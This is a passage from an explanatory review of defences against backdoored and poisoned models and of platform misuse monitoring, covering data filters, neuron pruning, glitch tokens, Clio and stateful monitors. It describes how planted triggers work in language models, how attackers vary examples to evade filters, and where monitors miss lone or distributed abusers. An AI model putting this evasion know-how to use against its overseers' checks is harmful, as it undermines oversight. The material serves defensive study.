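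The 2018 defences are also difficult to apply to pretraining. Pretraining text has no labels, so the developer would have to divide it by something else, such as topic or website. They would also have to train a model before they could inspect its activations, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Training a small model on a sample of the text would take less, but a random sample of 12 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion would contain only about 12 of the 250 planted documents. The small model would probably never learn the backdoor, so its activations would not reveal it.

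### Planted patterns and natural ones

A developer who knows how many planted examples to look for still has to decide what makes them different from the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that there is no general answer, because nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data.

They illustrate this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they added hats to some of the pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to label other things as cats if they had hats. Cats in hats are unusual, but they are still cats, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. In the second, nobody tampers with the data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model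 label the whole picture "tennis ball", because of the photographs in that class. An attacker could use the tennis ball just like a planted trigger.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test that supports this argument. The test applied activation clustering to images containing triggers that work on models trained on ordinary data. It used a score for how cleanly the two clusters separate to decide whether a set contained such images. The scores for sets with and without these images overlapped heavily, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

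The usual approach treats poisoned examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics. There, the guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no formal description of how photographs are distributed. Each defence therefore has to assume something else, and an attack can succeed by making the assumption false:

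| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model | The attacker makes them resemble clean examples there |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The trigger is an everyday object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Patterns found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | The model needs its rare examples |

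Activation clustering and spectral signatures both make the first assumption. The last assumption underlies defences that guarantee safety against any attack using fewer than a certain number of examples. These defences can work by making the model insensitive to small groups of examples, but Feldman's work on the long tail suggests that such a model would also lose useful knowledge.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with it are in the training set. For instance, g(k) could be the probability that the model gives such an example the label it has in the data. The strength of the feature is

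s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much the model gains from one more example. Suppose that ten pictures with a planted sticker give the model a 40% chance of answering "speed limit" when it sees the sticker on a new stop sign, and that an eleventh raises this to 46%. The strength at k = 10 is then 0.06. Adding one more picture with grass in it might raise the model's performance on pictures with grass by only 0.0001. Strength is therefore different from rarity, because some rare features teach the model very little.

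Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computing. To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues planted a mark in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm approximates strength more efficiently, then flags and removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. They report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

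One objection is that the strongest feature may be natural and useful. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a feature for which a model improves quickly with each picture. In a clean dataset, an algorithm that always removes the strongest feature would presumably remove something like that. They reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a more effective trigger, so there is no reason to flag the planted one first. This makes sense if every backdoor is equally bad. But a developer might reasonably worry more about a weak trigger that sometimes makes a model give dangerous advice than about a strong one that makes it mislabel images as tennis balls.

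### Filters that examine one example at a time

Developers often fine-tune models on conversations that the public contributes. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied how a contributor could plant examples that make the model more likely to reveal what other people contributed. In one model, the researchers could extract 2.4% of other people's questions almost word for word, and 50 planted examples raised that share to 8.8%.

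To test whether a filter could stop this, they mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers. They tried three anomaly detectors on the questions, on the answers and on both together. They also asked a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, safe and suitable for training. They set each detector to flag the most unusual 2%, close to the true share of planted examples, which a real developer would not have known.

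They summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector scored 0.378 out of a possible 1, with a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%, when it examined only the answers. With duplicates removed, those figures correspond to about 38 planted answers found, 60 missed and 65 ordinary answers flagged by mistake. Flagging the same number at random would have found about two planted answers. But the roughly 60 that the detector missed are more than the 50 that were enough for the attack to work.

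The same detector found none of the planted examples when it examined only the questions. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found none, and a developer could not have known in advance which combination would do best. The language model acting as a judge caught only about 4% of the planted examples. These were ordinary, relevant exchanges about mathematics with nothing harmful in them, so the judge had little reason to flag them when it examined them one at a time.

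Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running each detector, which may also have removed some of the evidence. When run on the questions, one detector flagged about 100, with a precision of only 2% and a recall of 40%, so it found two of just five planted questions. The 100 planted examples therefore seem to have shared about five questions, each repeated around 20 times. Counting repeated questions might have exposed them, at least until the attacker varied the wording, but Furukawa and Oprea do not report trying this.

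Filters did much better against the planted text in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether somebody else has trained a model on it. The owner plants text that teaches the model a secret response, then checks whether a suspect model gives it. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach the response. An NVIDIA quality classifier, which sorts documents by how well written and useful they are, marked all the planted text as low quality.

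Bouaziz and colleagues also measured the text's perplexity with one of Meta's Llama models. It averaged 8.6, and they conclude that a perplexity filter could remove the text too. The evidence for this is weaker because they give no figure for clean text. Text scoring 8.6 would pass the cut-off of 30 in *LegalOne*, although that cut-off is for a different scoring model. The quality classifier's recall was 100% on this text, but its precision is unknown because they don't report how much ordinary text it marks as low quality.

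The quality classifier succeeded because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make the text look natural, and it reads as a jumble of unrelated words and fragments. The planted mathematics examples looked like everything else in their dataset, so the filters had far fewer differences to detect. A filter's results on one kind of planted text are a poor guide to how well it will do on another.

### Looking for what planted examples share

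Even if each planted example looks natural, a small group of them still has to push the model towards the same mistake, so its members usually share something, such as a phrase or a false association between two things. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for such patterns in collections of images paired with text.

TraceGuard uses publicly available embedding models for the images and the text, so the developer doesn't have to train the model they want to protect. It calculates six scores for each image-text pair. Some compare neighbouring pairs, so a pair looks suspicious if its text is unlike the texts of similar images. Another score measures how often a phrase in the text recurs across the corpus, and another measures whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better with the texts of similar images.

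The filter combines these scores into five rankings and looks for pairs near the top of several of them. It then searches this suspicious group for phrases that are common there but uncommon in the whole corpus. If it finds one, it may remove every pair that contains the phrase, including those that ranked low, and keep the suspicious pairs that don't. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in the scores that separates a small group from the rest. The number of pairs it removes therefore depends on what it finds.

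Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the planted pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the planted pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. The researchers also tried removing a fixed 5% of the data. For five of the attacks, the table shows how often the trigger or planted association worked in models trained after each treatment.

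| Attack | No filter | Fixed 5% removed | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31% | 59% | 1% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68% | 69% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91% | 85% | 3% |
| MP-Nav | 94% | 74% | 1% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Removing a fixed percentage of the data can fail when the planted examples exceed that percentage. When the researchers raised the planted share to 20% in BadCLIP++, removing 5% of the data could eliminate at most a quarter of the planted examples, and the attack still worked 97.6% of the time. With TraceGuard's adjustable cut-off, it worked 4.0% of the time.

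Regrouping the suspicious pairs also made the selection much more accurate. For MP-Nav, the first selection contained only 5% of the planted pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones. After TraceGuard regrouped the pairs, the selection contained all the planted pairs and 4.4% of the clean ones. Moving the cut-off on the original ranking could not have done this, because catching more planted pairs would have required a longer list, which would still have included every clean pair already selected.

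High recall did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the planted pairs, but the attack worked about as often as before. A follow-up test removed only those planted pairs and kept all the clean data, and the attack still worked 79% of the time. Removing all the planted pairs reduced this to 1.6%. The remaining 9% were evidently enough for the attack to work, unlike the 57 images left in the worst CIFAR-10 result. A developer who has measured a filter's recall therefore still needs to train on the filtered data and test the resulting model.

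TraceGuard also removes data from collections that contain no planted pairs. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in such collections when they came from a single source, and 20% in one that combined several sources. When the researchers reduced the planted share in BadCLIP++ below 5%, TraceGuard missed the planted pairs at all four levels they tried. It may not always fail below 5%, but this is a poor sign for a pretraining corpus in which the planted share might be 0.00016%. When the share is that small, a developer may have more success working with the trained model, for example by pruning units that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

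An attacker who knows about the filter can make the planted examples less alike. Varying both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++ reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to 8%. The Text-Guided Backdoor was weakened less. Using two phrasings instead of one cut recall to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. A search for shared patterns therefore works better against such an attacker when the attack needs its examples to have more in common.

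## Checking parts of a model that are rarely active

A developer who can't find planted examples in the training data can look for their effects in the finished model. This is the only option when somebody else trained the model and the developer never sees the data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) designed a defence for this situation in *Fine-Pruning*. The developer needs some clean inputs with known correct answers, but doesn't need to know whether the model has a trigger or what it is.

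The defence measures the activations of the model's individual neurons. In the image and speech networks that Liu and colleagues studied, many neurons output exactly zero for many inputs. The researchers call these neurons dormant. Earlier experiments had found that inputs with a trigger activated some neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. This suggests that a network uses spare capacity to learn a backdoor. If so, removing the neurons that clean inputs seldom activate might remove the backdoor with little damage to ordinary performance.

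### Pruning the least active neurons

The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in one late layer.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked neuron and measure the model's accuracy on the clean inputs.
4. Repeat the third step until accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

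Average activation is only a rough guide to how often a neuron is active. A neuron that outputs 10 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest has an average of 0.1, the same as a neuron that outputs 0.1 every time. To measure frequency directly, a developer could calculate the share of inputs for which each neuron's output is above zero.

Liu and colleagues observed three rough phases as they pruned. The first neurons they removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack began to fail while accuracy on clean inputs held steady. Pruning then reached neurons the model uses for clean inputs, and accuracy fell.

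They tested the method on three attacks and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4 percentage points:

| Task | Trigger | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | A pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A pattern of noise | 77% | 13% |
| Recognising traffic signs | A sticky note on the sign | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop partly because any wrong label counted as a success, whereas the face attack had to make the model output the label of one particular person.

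The stopping rule depends on clean accuracy because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success. In these experiments, attack success dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, so a developer who stopped at half would have left the backdoors working.

### Why Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning

Pruning rarely active neurons can fail because harmful and ordinary behaviour can share neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the pruned model on clean data, which changes the neurons that clean inputs activate, including any that the backdoor also uses.

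Fine-tuning on clean data without pruning leaves dormant backdoor neurons unchanged, because the usual training method adjusts a neuron only if at least one training input activates it. In the original attacks, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success to 0% for faces, but only to 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, 2% and 28.8%, respectively. Against backdoors that shared neurons with ordinary behaviour, the combination reduced attack success to 0%, 0% and 36.6%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose.

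All three networks were of the same broad type, and Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence would work on other types.

### Evidence from language models

Fine-Pruning is harder to apply to current language models because many of their neurons rarely output exactly zero. Some neurons can also output negative values, so one that swings between large positive and large negative values may average near zero and look inactive. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this error.

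Researchers still use adapted versions of the method for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to the adapter, one component of models that take both images and text. This version ranks neurons by average activation, removes the largest share between 10% and 95% that lowers the model's performance by no more than 2.5%, and then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 clean examples.

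The best results on text-generating models come from a different way of choosing neurons. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested defences on five language models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. These were the average rates of attack success:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 65.18% |
| General-purpose pruning | 29.86% |
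| Fine-tuning for safety | 22.61% |
| Pruning neurons that respond to a trigger | 2.90% |

The general-purpose method appears to be Wanda, which developers use to make models smaller. Wanda takes activity into account, because it removes connections that have small weights or carry weak signals. But it noticeably lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

Li and colleagues propose the last method in the table. It searches for strings that act like the trigger, then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with those strings and on normal prompts without them. It weakens the neurons that change most, about 0.1% of the total. It selects a neuron only if its average is positive in both conditions and rises sharply, or if its average switches between positive and negative. It would therefore not select a neuron whose average is exactly zero on normal prompts, which is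 the kind Fine-Pruning looks for.

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) removed attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another. They chose the heads by measures such as how much each one affected the model's error, so they didn't use rare activation either. No one seems to have directly tested Fine-Pruning's original ranking on a large text-only language model yet.

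### Whether low activity implies harm

Even if a backdoor occupies inactive neurons, most inactive neurons may be harmless. In the 2018 experiments, the least active neurons were unrelated to the attack. Other inactive neurons may handle unusual but legitimate inputs, as Feldman's long-tail argument suggests.

Studies of compressed networks give some indirect evidence of what pruning can destroy, though they mostly remove small weights instead of inactive neurons. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 90% pruning, this was true of 637 classes. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were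 larger than the gains and fell on fewer classes.

They also asked 85 people to examine a sample of images, including some that pruned and unpruned networks tended to label differently. About 20% of those images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore affected both poorly labelled examples and valid but difficult ones.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) measured how removing weights from a network affects its errors on different groups of people. Their networks judged whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. However, the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for women.

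The paper's link between this difference and the rarity of blond men is weaker than it looks. These errors affected men who were not blond, and the rate rose from a low base of 0.93% to about 1.4%. The rate at which the networks missed blond men rose by 8.41%, compared with 40.30% for blond women, though they had already missed 62.65% of blond men before pruning. The gap between age groups was clearer, with the total error rate rising by 49% for older men and 8% for young men.

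Rarity may also matter less than difficulty. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) attributes unequal losses partly to how close a group's examples lie to the boundary between two labels. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned two older kinds of language model and found that the affected texts came from both rare and common classes, except the most common one. They tended to be longer and harder to read.

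There is little evidence on rare groups in large language models. *Less Is More?* (2025) examined whether pruned models summarise people's opinions fairly, but only in English. It calls for tests on languages with less text available, where we might expect losses on rare material to be worst.

### Features that fire very rarely or very often

Counting how often a neuron is active can mislead because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these responses with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a weighted combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the activations that ideally matches one concept. A feature fires when its weight in the combination is above zero.

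Some features that rarely fire are useful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, where half of the diaphragm sits too high. It fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, yet the description "elevation of the hemidiaphragm" predicted when it would fire with an F1 score of 0.97. Across all the features, how often a feature fired did not correlate with how easy it was to interpret.

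A feature that never fires may only reflect a problem with the autoencoder. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with the same autoencoder design, almost all features fired on GPT-2, but 72% never fired on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. It traces most of the difference to a few activations with large, nearly constant values, which can stop features from firing before training begins.

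A rare concept may also have no feature at all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that autoencoders have difficulty learning very rare features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the autoencoder had too few training images of birds with purple underparts to learn a feature for them, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed one. An autoencoder could likewise lack a feature for a backdoor trigger that never occurs in its training text, so a developer who checks every rare feature may still overlook the backdoor.

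Features that fire constantly are not necessarily harmful either, and there are usually few of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of an autoencoder's features fire on more than 90% of inputs, though in one extreme case 10.18% did. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions that these features represent and trained a new autoencoder, almost no frequent features appeared, so the features reflected something in the model itself. Many tracked ordinary things, such as the position in a sentence, the part of speech or how uncertain the model was about the next word.

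Rare features can survive compression. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared the features of three small language models before and after pruning. After removing 30% of the weights from Gemma 3, they found matches for 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. This seems to conflict with the losses on rare groups in image networks. But a match means only that the pruned model still has a similar direction, which it may no longer use well. Switching off features with good matches changed the model's output about as much as switching off features with poor matches.

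Borobia and colleagues also found that fewer than 4% of features matched when they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. Their results still suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on ordinary compression to remove a rarely used backdoor.

None of these studies tests whether a feature's firing rate predicts harmful behaviour in a language model. A developer who finds a suspicious rare feature can look at the inputs that make it fire, set it to zero and measure how the output changes. Those checks give better grounds for removing the feature than its firing rate does.

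### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Rarity is a much better guide to faults in a model's vocabulary. A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers often build the tokeniser from one dataset and train the model on another, so some tokens in the vocabulary rarely occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these tokens under-trained in *Fishing for Magikarp*, whose title refers to a notorious example, "SolidGoldMagikarp". Including such a token in a prompt can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

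Outsiders usually can't count tokens in the training data because developers keep it private. Land and Bartolo instead examine each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. In many models, a token's input embedding changes substantially only when the token occurs in training, so an unused token keeps unusually small numbers. Other models use the same embeddings for input and output. Training pushes the embeddings of tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo take the average embedding, u, of tokens known to be unused and calculate

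distance of token i = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

where Eᵢ is the token's embedding and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. A small distance suggests that the token is under-trained.

They checked their scores on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the scores closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. They then gave the model prompts that should have made it repeat a token, and counted the token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 were faulty, and 175 of these were among the 993 that ranked as most suspicious. Flagging that 2% of the vocabulary therefore caught 92% of the faulty tokens (recall), and 18% of the flagged tokens were faulty (precision), compared with 0.4% of all tokens.

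Comparing models that share a tokeniser supports the explanation. GPT-2 XL had 67 faulty tokens among the 999 candidates tested. GPT-J, which uses the same tokeniser but different training data, had 200.

These faults are mostly malfunctions, though Land and Bartolo warn that somebody could use such tokens to bypass a model's safeguards. But offensive content is not always rare. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of ethically concerning words that were prominent in the output weights of a small Qwen model, which implies that they were common in its training data.

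*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that faulty tokens persist in current models, but it uses a broader test, which labels a token faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this test, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary is faulty, as is 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only about 0.4% of tokens as faulty in an earlier Llama 3 model with a vocabulary of the same size. Models can also miscount the letters of common words, so many of the additional failures probably have causes other than rarity.

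Stopping the tokeniser from producing faulty tokens can damage normal ones, because tokenisers build long tokens by joining shorter ones. In the Qwen model, for example, the faulty fragment "rastructure" is a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the joining rules that produce faulty tokens in the Llama model, they repaired 37% of those tokens but made 9.7% of the normal ones fail, and the total number of failures rose. Their method keeps the rules and replaces a faulty token with equivalent pieces only where it occurs in the input. Across ten models, it repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average and caused no failures among the normal ones.

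## Comparing behaviour across many users

A model with no backdoor and no faulty tokens can still do harm if people misuse it. Sometimes a single request reveals the misuse, but in other cases a provider can see it only by comparing many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service. According to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or the charges that users paid.

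Comparing accounts can help because weak evidence from each one can combine into strong evidence. Suppose abusers are twice as likely as ordinary users to send a certain request. One such request is weak evidence of abuse, but ten accounts independently sending it is 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as likely if all ten are abusers as if none are. However, accounts often don't act independently. Ten students with the same homework may send the same request within an hour, and then the ten requests are hardly better evidence than one.

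### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without staff having to read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in several steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Clio embeds each summary.
3. K-means, the algorithm used in activation clustering, groups similar summaries. A large run can produce thousands of clusters.
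4. Clio discards any cluster that has too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A stronger model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the title captures what is distinctive.
6. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to much narrower clusters. Because it compares summaries rather than the original text, it can group requests that have the same purpose but different wording. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

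Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right topic. On a second invented set, which covered harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. The second figure is more relevant to finding misuse, though the researchers think the test itself partly caused the lower score, because Claude had written some of the harmful conversations evasively and some of the topics overlapped.

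### Coordinated spam and classifier errors

In one run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations where many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt structure. Clio also flagged several high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

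In each case, the cluster was only the start of an investigation. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's clusters, because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so the method's precision is unknown.

They also used Clio to look for errors made by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they did not match pointed to possible mistakes.

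Some clusters had many flags but low ratings, which suggests false positives. They included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in CVs made these requests look like attempts to track somebody. Other clusters had high ratings but few flags, which suggests false negatives. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

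Grouping the errors makes them easier to fix. One flagged CV could be a one-off mistake, but a cluster of them suggests that the classifier has learned something wrong about CVs. However, the method treats Claude's ratings as correct. On 200 conversations that people also rated, Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. If Claude and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, their ratings will agree and the cluster will not stand out.

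### What a privacy minimum hides

The minimum number of accounts is one of several protections in Clio, and it protects people whose conversations are so unusual that even a summary might identify them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the final cluster descriptions contained none.

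The minimum can hide a lone harmful user. Anthropic does not publish its minimum, but suppose it is 20 accounts and one person has 300 conversations about poisoning somebody. If these conversations form their own cluster, Clio discards it because it contains only one account. If they end up in a cluster with thousands of chemistry questions, Clio keeps the cluster but will probably give it a title about chemistry homework. The minimum can also hide small groups. If 30 people share a harmful interest and k-means splits them into two clusters of 15, Clio discards both.

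For this reason, Anthropic does not apply the minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations. It also skips the final privacy check and restricts the results to a few authorised staff, who can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. These changes keep small clusters in the results but give users less privacy. They don't help when a lone user's conversations are inside a much larger cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A provider still needs classifiers that examine each conversation separately.

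### Adding up weak suspicions as requests arrive

Clio analyses a batch of past conversations, so it may find an attack only after the damage is done. Repeating the whole analysis for every new request would be too slow. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works as requests arrive. "Stateful" means it keeps a record of earlier requests, including those from other accounts. It is meant to catch cyberattacks in which one attacker divides the work among several accounts.

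For each new request, the monitor does the following:

1. A language model gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based only on the conversation it belongs to.
2. The monitor embeds the conversation and adds it to the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. It stores the request and its score in that cluster, leaving out duplicates.
4. It calls for a second review if the request has a high score, or if the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious requests from other sessions.
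5. In the second review, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones and decides whether they belong to one attack. If so, the monitor refuses the request.

The monitor decides whether a cluster has enough suspicious requests by adding up the cluster's highest scores. Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger a review, while the five highest scores in a cluster need to total 2.5. Five accounts that each send one request scoring 0.55 would reach 2.75 and trigger a review, although no single request would. Removing duplicates prevents one harmless customer from triggering a review by sending the same borderline request five times.

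The clustering only selects which requests the second model reads together, and that model judges them by their content. This helps close the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described. It also keeps the delay small, since about 99% of requests never need the second review.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated attacks mixed with harmless coding and web sessions from public datasets. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused anything. The table compares it with an ordinary monitor that examines one conversation at a time:

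| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

They also counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the count was 25.4 for the stateful monitor, which caught 85.0% of attacks, and 37.2 for an ordinary monitor, which caught 68.3%. These appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe the slowest detections. Part of the difference may come from the stateful monitor's higher recall, because a missed attack is counted at its full length.

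Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the monitor's lead was 6 to 12 percentage points with the smaller amount of harmless traffic and about 11 points with the larger amount, and the two comparisons use different false-positive rates. The table does show that the task gets harder. With ten times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, whereas it had achieved similar recall at about 3% or less with the smaller amount. One likely reason is that more harmless requests with moderate scores end up in the same clusters and push them over the threshold.

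In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 4.30% means interrupting about 1,170 harmless ones. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, which revealed another source of false positives. Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and made later requests in that cluster look suspicious. The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because people reused variations of the same attempt across accounts.

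The harmless traffic in these tests came from a few public datasets. Real customers influence one another and respond to the same events, so the tests may understate how often harmless accounts resemble a coordinated group.

### Why ordinary users also move together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), an October preprint by a single independent researcher, examines this problem with real conversations. Khilar asks whether a provider can detect distillation (training one model on another's answers) from requests alone when payment and network records do not link the accounts.

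Khilar argues that the behaviour of ordinary users determines what a provider can detect. Students work on the same problems before a deadline, people follow the same trends, and a company may run one script from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group of accounts will therefore find one every week. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider has to set a threshold that the most coordinated harmless group exceeds only that often. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier, and the monitor can detect only campaigns that score above it.

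When a harmless group behaves exactly like a campaign, no better detector can separate them using requests alone. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears, and let α be the highest acceptable share of weeks with a false alarm. Then

share of campaigns detected ≤ α / π

Suppose a research team tests a model in 20% of weeks, and its requests look just like those of a distillation campaign. A detector that caught 5% of such campaigns would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the team's testing weeks, which is 1% of all weeks. If α, the limit on false alarms, is 1%, the detector cannot catch more than 5% of the campaigns.

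Khilar tested detectors on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each internet address as an account. Each test week included 50 colluding accounts, which sent as many requests as typical users. Khilar developed the detectors on earlier data, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. Three detectors caught simple campaigns, with questions from a mathematics dataset, in 86%, 97% and 100% of the later weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier weeks, methods that examined one account at a time had caught almost none.

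When one of the detectors fired in the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. Its output would be useful to an investigator but would not be a complete list of accounts to ban.

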